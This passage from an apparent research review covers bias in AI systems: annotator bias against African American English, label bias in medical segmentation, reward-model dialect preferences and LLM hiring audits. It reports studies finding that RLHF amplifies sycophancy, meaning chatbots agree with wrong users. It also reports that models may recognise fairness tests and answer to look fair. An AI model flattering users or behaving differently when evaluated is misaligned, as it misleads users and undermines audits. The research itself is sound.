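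Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when the algorithm chose the target areas and days when it did not. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the areas. Those areas also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

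The Markup (2021) notes that PredPol's founders conducted this research and argued that the software did no worse than human analysts. The random assignment makes that comparison fairly convincing for arrests, but the comparison doesn't show that either method was fair, since the analysts' choices may have been biased too. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in an arrest.

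The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Divisions switched between the algorithm's map and the analyst's from day to day, so any records that patrols created while using one map would have been available for making the other on later days. A loop could have distorted both maps equally and left no difference between them. A loop was also less likely with the crimes chosen, because victims report most burglaries and car thefts themselves.

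The doubling of arrests inside the target areas matters for systems that learn from arrests. If the algorithm had used those arrests as data, it would have received many more records from the places it chose, whatever the reason for the increase. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be justified if such software uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue. To measure a feedback loop directly, researchers would need to follow one department's predictions for several years and compare them with a survey of crime that doesn't depend on where the police patrol.

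## How people who label data and rate answers shape a model

Some labels come from records kept for other purposes, such as police records and hospital bills, but many others exist only because a developer paid people to produce them. These people, called annotators, label data for training or testing a model, for example by marking posts as offensive or tracing a tumour on a scan. They also choose between answers from chatbots, and developers use those choices to train the chatbots.

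### From one judgement to a label

Developers usually write instructions, recruit annotators, have several of them judge each item, combine their answers into a single label, and train a model to predict it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled this way. The smaller one has about 25,000 tweets. Its creators started their search from 1,000 terms in a database of hate speech. At least three crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The larger collection has about 100,000 tweets, and five crowdworkers judged each one.

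The instructions annotators receive can change their answers. Sap and colleagues showed annotators tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that is common among Black Americans. Annotators said yes 27% of the time when asked whether a tweet offended them, and 43% of the time when asked whether it could offend anyone.

Where annotators are recruited also matters. The annotators in that experiment came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace where people who don't speak the dialect are over-represented, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021). Three quarters of the annotators were white.

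Combining annotators' answers can remove a minority's view completely. Suppose 20% of annotators speak a dialect and know that a certain phrase is harmless, while the other 80% take it for an insult. The developer assigns annotators to posts at random and uses the majority's answer as the label.

| Annotators per post | Posts with the phrase that end up labelled harmless |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10% |
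| 5 | 6% |
| 15 | 0.4% |

With five annotators, a post gets the label "harmless" only if at least three of them speak the dialect, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{5-k} \approx 0.058$$

These labels mark the phrase as offensive 94% of the time. If a model trained on them flags any post with a predicted chance of being offensive above 50%, it will flag every post that contains the phrase. Its decisions will not reflect the views of the one annotator in five who consistently judged the phrase inoffensive.

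Majority voting among annotators works well against random mistakes, but it can't distinguish a careless minority from one that understands a phrase better. Paying for more annotators makes this problem worse.

### African American English and offensive-language labels

In both collections, tweets in African American English were much more likely to have a label such as "offensive" or "abusive". Sap and colleagues trained a model on each collection and compared how often it wrongly gave such a label to tweets in African American English and to tweets in the English more typical of white users.

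| Training data and label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These false positive rates are measured against the annotators' labels. If annotators wrongly marked some harmless tweets as offensive, a model that did the same would be counted as correct, so the real rates could be higher. Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the model trained on the smaller collection correctly classified 94% of the tweets in African American English and only 88% of the others.

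The pattern also appeared in new data, a set of tweets by people who had reported their own race. On average, the model trained on the smaller collection gave the label "offensive" a probability of 20.0% for Black authors' tweets and 13.5% for white authors' tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias in the same direction in models trained on each of five Twitter collections.

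The annotators may not be the only cause. A search that starts from a list of slurs will also find tweets by Black users who have reclaimed some of those words, which could link the dialect to offensive labels even if the annotators were careful. To isolate the annotators' effect, Sap and colleagues collected new judgements of 1,351 tweets. They told some annotators the likely dialect of each tweet, encouraged others to consider the author's likely race, and gave a third group neither prompt. The share of tweets in African American English judged possibly offensive to someone was 42.5% with no prompt, 33.1% with the dialect prompt and 30.1% with the race prompt.

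The annotators' judgements therefore depended on what they knew about the speaker. The experiment doesn't show which judgements were right, and some annotators may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the dialect's speakers understand many of these phrases as harmless, which is a good reason to trust the lower figures more.

Annotators may misjudge a dialect because they are unfamiliar with it or because they are prejudiced. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) measured annotators' beliefs as well as their ratings. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), annotators with more racist beliefs called anti-Black language toxic less often and African American English toxic more often. Telling annotators about the dialect might correct a misunderstanding but would probably do less to reduce prejudice. Hiring experts may not help much either,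 since *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* cites evidence that experts and crowdworkers show similar biases.

Perspective API, a widely used tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scores how toxic a text is. It was trained on such judgements from crowdworkers who saw no information about the author. In Sap and colleagues' test, it scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and an equivalent phrase in African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday", at 95%. *Annotators with Attitudes* found that its scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs. The service will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

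Such labels can also affect language models that are not trained on them. Developers use automatic filters to remove toxic or low-quality text before training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that these filters disproportionately remove African American English, and that this dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training sets.

### Whether newer models still do it

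Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 language models available in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models judged 20 short, angry or frustrated messages, each written in both standard American English and African American English with the same content. Eighteen of the 19 called the African American English versions toxic more often, by an average of 9 percentage points. All 19 judged them angrier on average, by 15 points.

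The gaps were much larger on a separate set of 15 self-introductions. The models were 77 points less likely to say that the African American English versions had a professional tone. That result is harder to interpret, because many people take "professional tone" to mean standard English. Whether a message is toxic shouldn't depend on its grammar, so the 9-point gap in toxicity ratings is better evidence of bias, though it comes from a small sample of 20 messages written by researchers. The test did not include the strongest models now available, which came out later.

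Language models increasingly do the annotators' work, so this bias can end up in the labels for other models. A common safeguard is to check a small sample of a model's labels against human ones, but Törnberg warns that this is unlikely to reveal the bias. If the human labels contain the same bias, a model that repeats it will score well on the check.

### Why agreement is a poor ceiling

When annotators share an error, how often they agree is not a reliable measure of the best a model could do. Developers often treat it as one after measuring agreement to check their labels. If two people agree on 82% of posts, for example, a model that matches the labels 82% of the time would seem to have reached the human limit.

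Suppose each annotator labels about 90% of posts correctly. Their mistakes might be independent, or they might all misread the same 10% of posts in the same way.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 82% | 100% |
| Majority of five is right | 99% | 90% |
| Measured score of a model that is always right | 99% | 90% |
| Measured score of a model that copies the majority | 100% | 100% |

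People agree most where the labels are worst. In the first column, two people agree only 82% of the time, but a perfect model would score 99%, so agreement isn't a ceiling on a model's score. In the second column, the agreement figure makes the labels look flawless, although a tenth of them are wrong.

Annotators also agree partly by chance. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time about whether a tweet could offend anyone, but their kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, was only 0.48. Kappa corrects for chance matches but not for shared mistakes, which raise it just as shared correct answers do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that people who rate chatbot answers under the same conditions can become biased in the same direction, and that the usual quality checks based on agreement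 won't then remove the bias.

### Outlines on medical images

A label on a medical image is often an outline, such as the outline of a tumour. Doctors may use it to plan surgery or radiotherapy, and developers train software to draw it, a task known as segmentation. Tracing thousands of scans by hand is slow, so many datasets contain outlines that another program drew and a person sometimes corrected.

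*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) used breast scans from 1,506 patients, each with one outline from expert radiologists and one from software. The software's outlines were worse for younger women. The researchers trained models on one kind of outline or the other, with 349 patients in each age group. The scores measure overlap with the test outlines, where 100 is a perfect match.

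| Training outlines | Test outlines | Aged 40 or under | Aged 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 73.0 | 77.0 | 4.0 |
| Expert | Software | 69.4 | 75.0 | 5.6 |
| Software | Expert | 68.0 | 74.6 | 6.6 |

Training on the software's outlines widened the real gap by 66%. Testing the expert-trained model against the software's outlines exaggerated its gap by 40%. These percentages are rough, because scores vary a lot between patients and each gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A gap remained even when experts had drawn every outline, so biased labels were only part of the problem. Younger women's tumours were larger and more varied, and giving each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases did not remove the gap.

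In a later study, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) changed the labels deliberately so that they knew the correct answers. They began with 30,000 photographs of faces, then shrank the outlines for a growing share of the women and left the men's unchanged. The table shows how much overlap differed between men and women, in percentage points.

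| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap against correct outlines | Gap against the altered outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 10.0 |

As the labels got worse, the real gap tripled, but an auditor who had only the altered labels would have seen it shrink slightly. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a correct outline contains 100 pixels, a shrunken one contains 80 of them, and the model always outlines men correctly. If 40% of the women's outlines are shrunken, the model might still outline women correctly. The real gap is then zero, but the model scores only 80% on the shrunken test outlines, so the measured gap is 8 points. If 75% are shrunken, the model is likely to learn the smaller shape. The real gap is then 20 points, but the measured gap is only 5 because the model's mistakes match most of the women's test outlines.

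The study also used 2,394 photographs of skin lesions, each outlined by two to five annotators. Some annotators traced lesions tightly and others loosely. The researchers gave loose outlines to half, and then all, of the images of darker skin. The score measured against the altered labels stayed nearly constant. When half the outlines were replaced, the real gap between lighter and darker skin was about 20 points. The replacements did not cause all of that gap, because the data already had signs that images of darker skin were labeled worse or were harder to trace.

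Parikh and colleagues looked for those signs by training models on part of the data and counting the pixels in the rest where a model's confident prediction differed from the label. On the faces, this estimate of the error rate for women rose from 3.1% with the original outlines to 15.0% when half the outlines were too small. The signal was weaker when all of them were too small, because a model that has learned an error makes predictions that match the wrong labels.

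### How a preference becomes a reward

Annotators also influence how chatbots answer. In preference training, they see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a score, called its reward, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. Most reward models assume a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, in which *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the rewards of answers *a* and *b*:

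$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(a)-r(b)))}$$

If 60% of raters prefer *a*, solving the formula for the difference gives

$$r(a)-r(b) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The reward gap is the same whether every rater wavers between the answers or 60% firmly want *a* and 40% firmly want *b*, so the reward model can't represent the split between the two groups.

The next stage turns this modest gap into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the training, in which the chance of each answer *y* becomes

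$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here *π*_base is the chatbot's behaviour before this stage, and *β* measures how strongly the training pushes towards reward. If the chatbot started out equally likely to give *a* or *b*, the odds of *a* become 1.5 to the power *β*. It gives *a* 60% of the time when *β* is 1, 88% when *β* is 5, and 98% when *β* is 10, even though two fifths of the raters preferred *b*.

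### Raters who like agreement

Raters' influence matters most when they systematically prefer something other than a better answer. Shapira and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater might find such an answer kinder, or might share the user's mistake. Training a model on these preferences can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

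Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a false answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers got the higher average reward. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing had earned the higher average reward, and less often on the rest.

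So the reward models pushed towards the truth on most questions. Even if raters generally like agreement, the model won't necessarily become sycophantic, because the formula gives great weight to lopsided votes. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons, and reject an absurd one by 99 to 1 in a tenth. The nine contribute 9 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 3.6, and the tenth contributes ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, so the agreeing answers get a lower average reward than the alternatives. Developers can't assume that raters will be so firm about subtler mistakes, which users are most likely to miss.

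### Dialect and opinion in reward models

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers, before and after translation rules turned the questions and answers into African American English. After translation, the models' accuracy at picking the better answer fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For a request for a partner's phone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in standard English but scored the answer that revealed the PIN higher in African American English.

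All 17 models gave higher scores to answers in standard English than to the same answers translated into African American English. Awkward translations could explain part of this gap, since reviewers had rated the output of the sound-based translation rules as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, nine models gave higher scores to African American English and six to standard English. But these texts were mostly social media posts with no question attached. Neither test therefore settles whether the models penalise African American English in answers.

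In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models. Elle kept the answer fixed and changed only the dialect of the question. On average, the models gave higher rewards when algorithm problems were written in standard English and when logic and planning problems were written in African American English, but all the differences were small.

The two studies measure different things, and Mire and colleagues' is more relevant to how a chatbot learns to speak. In the idealised training above, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes nothing, because only differences between the answers count. Giving every answer a lower reward because the question is in dialect would therefore do no harm by itself. A preference for answers in standard English would push the chatbot towards standard English. Mire and colleagues found that preference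 in all 17 models, even when the question was in African American English. Some users may want a chatbot to answer in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

Reward models also favour some groups' opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven reward models on 493 questions from US opinion surveys and compared the answers they rewarded with the answers of 60 groups of respondents. The order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was similar across the models, which on average came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education. Prompts that asked a model to favour a particular group's views did not overcome the bias.

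The study is better evidence that reward models lean in the same direction than of where that lean comes from. It does not show that Southerners rated the training data, because developers seldom publish who their raters were, and a reward model usually starts as a language model that already reflects opinions in its training text. The seven models were also small, public ones.

### Keeping the disagreement

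One response is to train a model to predict what share of annotators would object to a post, or how each group of annotators would judge it, instead of a single label. Elle (2025) warns that training towards a single correct answer risks flattening the range of views in a society. In the earlier example, a model trained on shares would learn that 80% of annotators object to the disputed phrase, while a model trained on the majority vote would learn only that the phrase is offensive. A platform could then treat a post containing that phrase differently from one that everybody objects to.

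Predicting the share of annotators who object would not by itself protect the dialect's speakers. A platform that removed any post that more than half of annotators objected to would still remove all of theirs. To change the outcome, it would have to raise the threshold or give more weight to people who know the dialect. Weighting requires annotators to disclose personal details and someone to decide which groups count for which posts. Members of a group also disagree with each other.

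Another objection is the cost of more annotators. Estimating a 20% share to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 annotators per post, but most datasets have three to five. A model can combine evidence from many similar posts, so it doesn't need 60 for each, but it needs enough annotators from every group whose view it is meant to learn.

The hardest objection to preserving disagreement is that some of it deserves no weight. Careless annotators disagree with careful ones, and when two outlines on a medical image conflict, one may be wrong. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, annotators with racist beliefs differed consistently from the others, so a method that preserves every consistent minority view would preserve theirs. Someone still has to judge whose view should decide the label, and a majority vote lets developers make that choice without defending it. Developers can at least publish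 the individual answers alongside the final label so that other people can count the votes differently. Because the answers already exist, this has little downside if the annotators stay anonymous.

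## Language models and human employers tested on the same applications

Employers now use language models to screen job applications. This task has an unusually good human baseline because researchers have sent employers invented applications for decades to measure discrimination. In these studies, called correspondence audits, matched applications differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two groups that are invited to the next stage. Nobody has to decide who deserved an interview, so the method avoids treating past human decisions as correct answers.

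### How employers respond to names

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the CVs distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and half distinctively Black names, such as Jamal Jones. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name helped about as much as eight more years of experience. A better CV also seemed to help applicants with white names more, raising their callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%. The rate for applicants with Black names rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could be chance.

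Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) provide the larger and more recent baseline in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Men and women did equally well on average because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

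The racial gap also varied between companies. The most biased fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. If each company received a similar number of applications, the gap was about 5 points in that fifth and under 1.5 points at the other companies. If every company instead used one model with a gap of 2.1 points, Black applicants would lose as many interviews in total but would have no fairer companies to apply to.

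This baseline may not be purely human. Eighty-three of the 108 companies ran their hiring websites through outside providers, which often advertise automatic screening. The racial gap varied much less between providers than between companies (a standard deviation of 0.6 points against 1.9), so the providers' software probably doesn't explain why some companies were more biased than others. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the average gap came from people.

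### How bias in text reaches a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Suppose the words "the nurse said that" appear 100 times, followed by "she" 80 times and "he" 20 times. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives "she" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

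$$-0.8 \ln q - 0.2 \ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest when *q* is 0.8, so the model learns the proportion in the text, whether that proportion comes from prejudice or from an accurate record of who works as a nurse. If the model always writes the most likely word, it will write "she" every time.

Names and groups pick up associations in the same way. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which simpler models of word meaning, trained on ordinary text, had associations like those people show on the Implicit Association Test, which requires them to pair groups with good or bad words under time pressure.

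Developers then train the model further, partly with reward models built from human preferences. This training can teach a model to avoid openly prejudiced statements while leaving the associations in place. Hofmann and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 in models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that the models portrayed African Americans fairly positively when a prompt stated their race, but judged them negatively when only their dialect implied it.

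In 2025 Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test for language models. *Could you be wrong* (2025) gives the example of asking a model to match the names John and Sara with words such as "professional" and "kitchen". Most of the models passed tests for explicit bias but still made stereotyped matches.

The models in both studies are now old, but newer tests still show hidden bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of tweets that had the same meaning but were in two different dialects. It found more bias when the models compared the tweets directly. Törnberg also found dialect bias in nearly all of 19 models available in early 2026. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* found that letting models reason before they answer reduces implicit bias, but only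 in some cases. All three tests predate the strongest current models.

Associations like these are weak evidence about hiring, because researchers dispute what the Implicit Association Test measures in people, and a model that links Sara with "kitchen" might still judge her CV fairly. A correspondence audit instead tests the hiring decision itself.

### Fourteen models in the employer's place

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed Kline and colleagues' design as closely as they could, with language models in place of employers. They took 6,006 entry-level job postings from a similar mix of large companies and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the name. In each prompt, the researchers told the model to act as a hiring manager, showed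 it one candidate, and asked it to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They set the models to always give their most likely answer.

Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white name got a callback, *c* the number in which only the Black name did, and *N* the number of all pairs, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{N} \times 100$$

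For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, which gives a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names. In the table, a positive race gap favours white names, and a positive gender gap favours men.

| Model | Year | Callback rate | Race gap (95% interval) | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | −5.80 |
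| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 |
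| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

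None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names. Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast also leaned towards Black names, but not significantly after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four had no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. Of the 12 later models tested, ten favoured women and two had no clear gap. The companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment treated men and women equally on average, so Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 5.8 points in favour of women is further from the human baseline than any model's racial gap.

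A model's gap can be near zero even if the names affected its answers. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs (12%), but 1,382 favoured the white name and 1,421 the Black name, so they nearly cancelled out. The model may have responded to particular names, or its answers may have varied at random despite the settings.

GPT-oss-120b also called back 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the two tests used similar candidates and the same postings. Gao and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is far larger than the effect of race or gender on the model's answers.

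### Is the model's gap the same as the human one?

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap looks almost identical to that of the large companies, but the similarity is misleading because the companies contacted about a quarter of applicants, while the model accepted nine in ten. Gao and colleagues describe the model's gap as larger because they compare it with a human figure of 1.6 points, but Kline and colleagues' main estimate is 2.1 points.

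The table compares the gaps in two other ways. The callback ratio is the white callback rate divided by the Black one. The odds of a callback are the number of callbacks for each rejection, and the odds ratio divides the white odds by the Black odds:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_b/(1-p_b)}$$

| | Boston and Chicago employers | 108 large companies | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
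| Callback rate, white names (*p*_w) | 9.7% | 25.1% | about 92% |
| Callback rate, Black names (*p*_b) | 6.5% | 23.0% | about 90% |
| Gap in points | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Callback ratio | 1.50 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Odds ratio | 1.55 | 1.12 | 1.30 |

GPT-3.5-turbo seems less biased than the large companies by the callback ratio but more biased by the odds ratio. If an employer made the model as selective as those companies and the odds ratio stayed at 1.30, the gap would grow to nearly 5 percentage points. Nobody has tested whether the odds ratio would stay the same, so the study can't show whether GPT-3.5-turbo was more or less biased than human employers.

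The tasks also differed. An employer has a limited number of interviews to offer, whereas a model that judges one candidate at a time can accept everyone. When a company contacted an applicant, it was making a real decision, which may have involved several people and some software, while the models' answers had no consequences. Both experiments covered only entry-level jobs, but Gao and colleagues picked theirs by looking for words such as "analyst" and "assistant" in the title, so the mix of work may not match that in Kline and colleagues' sample. Neither experiment had real applicants, so neither shows who would have been hired.

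The models also saw only the company, job title, location and date of each posting, without a description of the job. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) suggests that the omission could matter. It found that models anyone can download favoured non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and penalised them when it used coded exclusionary language, such as an emphasis on cultural fit. The same model could therefore favour different groups at two employers that word their advertisements differently.

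### Why later models might favour Black names

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality, and that better methods then brought them back towards it. The results for OpenAI's three main models fit this explanation, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But Gao and colleagues didn't test the explanation, which would require comparing the same model before and after the later training. Newer models also differ from older ones in training text, size and design. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B came out only four months apart, yet the smaller one favoured Black names by 3 points and the larger one had no clear gap.

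The claim that the direction reversed between 2023 and 2024 also depends on a single model from 2023. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Tamkin and colleagues that had already found models favouring women and minorities. Gao and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues that found no detectable bias, but they point out that the CVs in that study differed in more than race, which makes its result harder to interpret.

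The claim that recent models often favour Black and female candidates has more support, but it doesn't always hold. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Karvonen and Marks that found gaps of up to 12 points in that direction when the prompts included realistic context. It also cites a 2025 study of about 361,000 CVs, in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men.

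Another possibility is that newer models recognise the test. Gao and colleagues took some of their names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list, which is famous in economics, so a model may have been trained on descriptions of the experiment and learned which answer looks fair.

### How the design of an audit affects its result

Vohra and Ravikiran checked how often models recognise such tests and asked whether the form of the question changes the result. In Lukk's (2026) benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of these claimants when ranking requests side by side. If hiring worked the same way, an auditor could reverse a model's apparent bias by changing the form of the question.

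The researchers wrote 12 invented applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and put 40 different names on every one. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in groups of four. The researchers planned to compare Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women with men. Repeating these four comparisons for each of the three areas and three response formats makes 36 in total.

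With 36 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance even if no model had any bias. The researchers therefore used a standard correction that makes the threshold stricter, and none of the comparisons was significant after it. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and its confidence interval included zero. Black names got slightly higher ratings, by 0.05 points on the five-point scale, but this difference wasn't significant after the correction.

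These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gao and colleagues. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1 point in Gao and colleagues' study. If the other four models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study had no gap, a gap of that size in Qwen would have moved the five-model average by only 0.2 points.

### How small an effect could the audit find?

Finding no bias is informative only if the study could have detected bias that was there. A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the effect is about 2.8 times the standard error:

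$$\text{detectable effect} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{standard error}$$

For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the standard error was 0.167 points, so the smallest detectable effect was about 0.47 points. An average gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.1 points would almost certainly have shown up.

The rankings were less precise. At first, the hiring data were sufficient to detect only differences of about 0.25 places or more, nearly four times the largest penalty in the aid benchmark, 0.067 places. Vohra and Ravikiran then collected 12,000 more placements and could rule out any average penalty for Black names above 0.052 places. They didn't collect more data for lending and triage, where a penalty of 0.067 places could still have gone unnoticed.

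The researchers also checked their analysis by adding artificial gaps of known size, called planted disparities, to the data and seeing whether the method found them. In the triage rankings, it estimated a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. For planted gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were close, but their intervals included zero. The method therefore detects moderate bias reliably but can miss bias as small as that in the aid benchmark.

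### List position and recognising the test

A candidate's place in the list had at least as much effect as the names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049. The gap between the two effects could be due to chance, so the data don't show that position matters more than names. Vohra and Ravikiran varied the order so that each racial group appeared equally often in each position. If an employer always listed candidates alphabetically, people with surnames early in the alphabet could gain a small advantage every time.

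An imbalance also briefly misled Vohra and Ravikiran. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to get ratings 0.32 points lower. But the schedule for that part of the study had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. The gap disappeared once both groups had the same mix of applications. Without this check, an auditor would have wrongly reported strong bias against Black applicants.

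Models often recognised the most obvious tests. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When the researchers later showed the models these requests and asked what they were for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, and described those requests as fairness tests just as often. They may therefore have given equal ranks because that is the sensible answer for identical qualifications, rather than to hide a preference.

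The models rarely recognized the test when it was less obvious. The recognition rate fell to 2% when the four applications differed in quality, and to 0% for single applications. A multiple-choice version of the question gave much higher rates, including 70% for the groups of applications that differed in quality. But it also gave 74% for similar groups with no difference in race or gender, so the option "a test of fairness" probably suggested the answer. The models in Gao and colleagues' study also saw one candidate at a time, so recognition is unlikely to explain their results, though it remains possible because the two studies used different names and mostly different models.

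### Salaries, and CVs that differ in more than the name

In November 2026, Keita and colleagues found a much more consistent gender gap, using older models and stronger signals of identity. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, estimated a salary for each version, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Each model did this once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training.

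On average, every model in both roles gave the male version a higher salary, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Telling the model it was an expert with fairness training didn't reliably narrow the gap. Differences between racial groups were less consistent. They are also hard to interpret, because in a separate check four models identified the white versions as white only 8% of the time and mostly answered that they couldn't tell.

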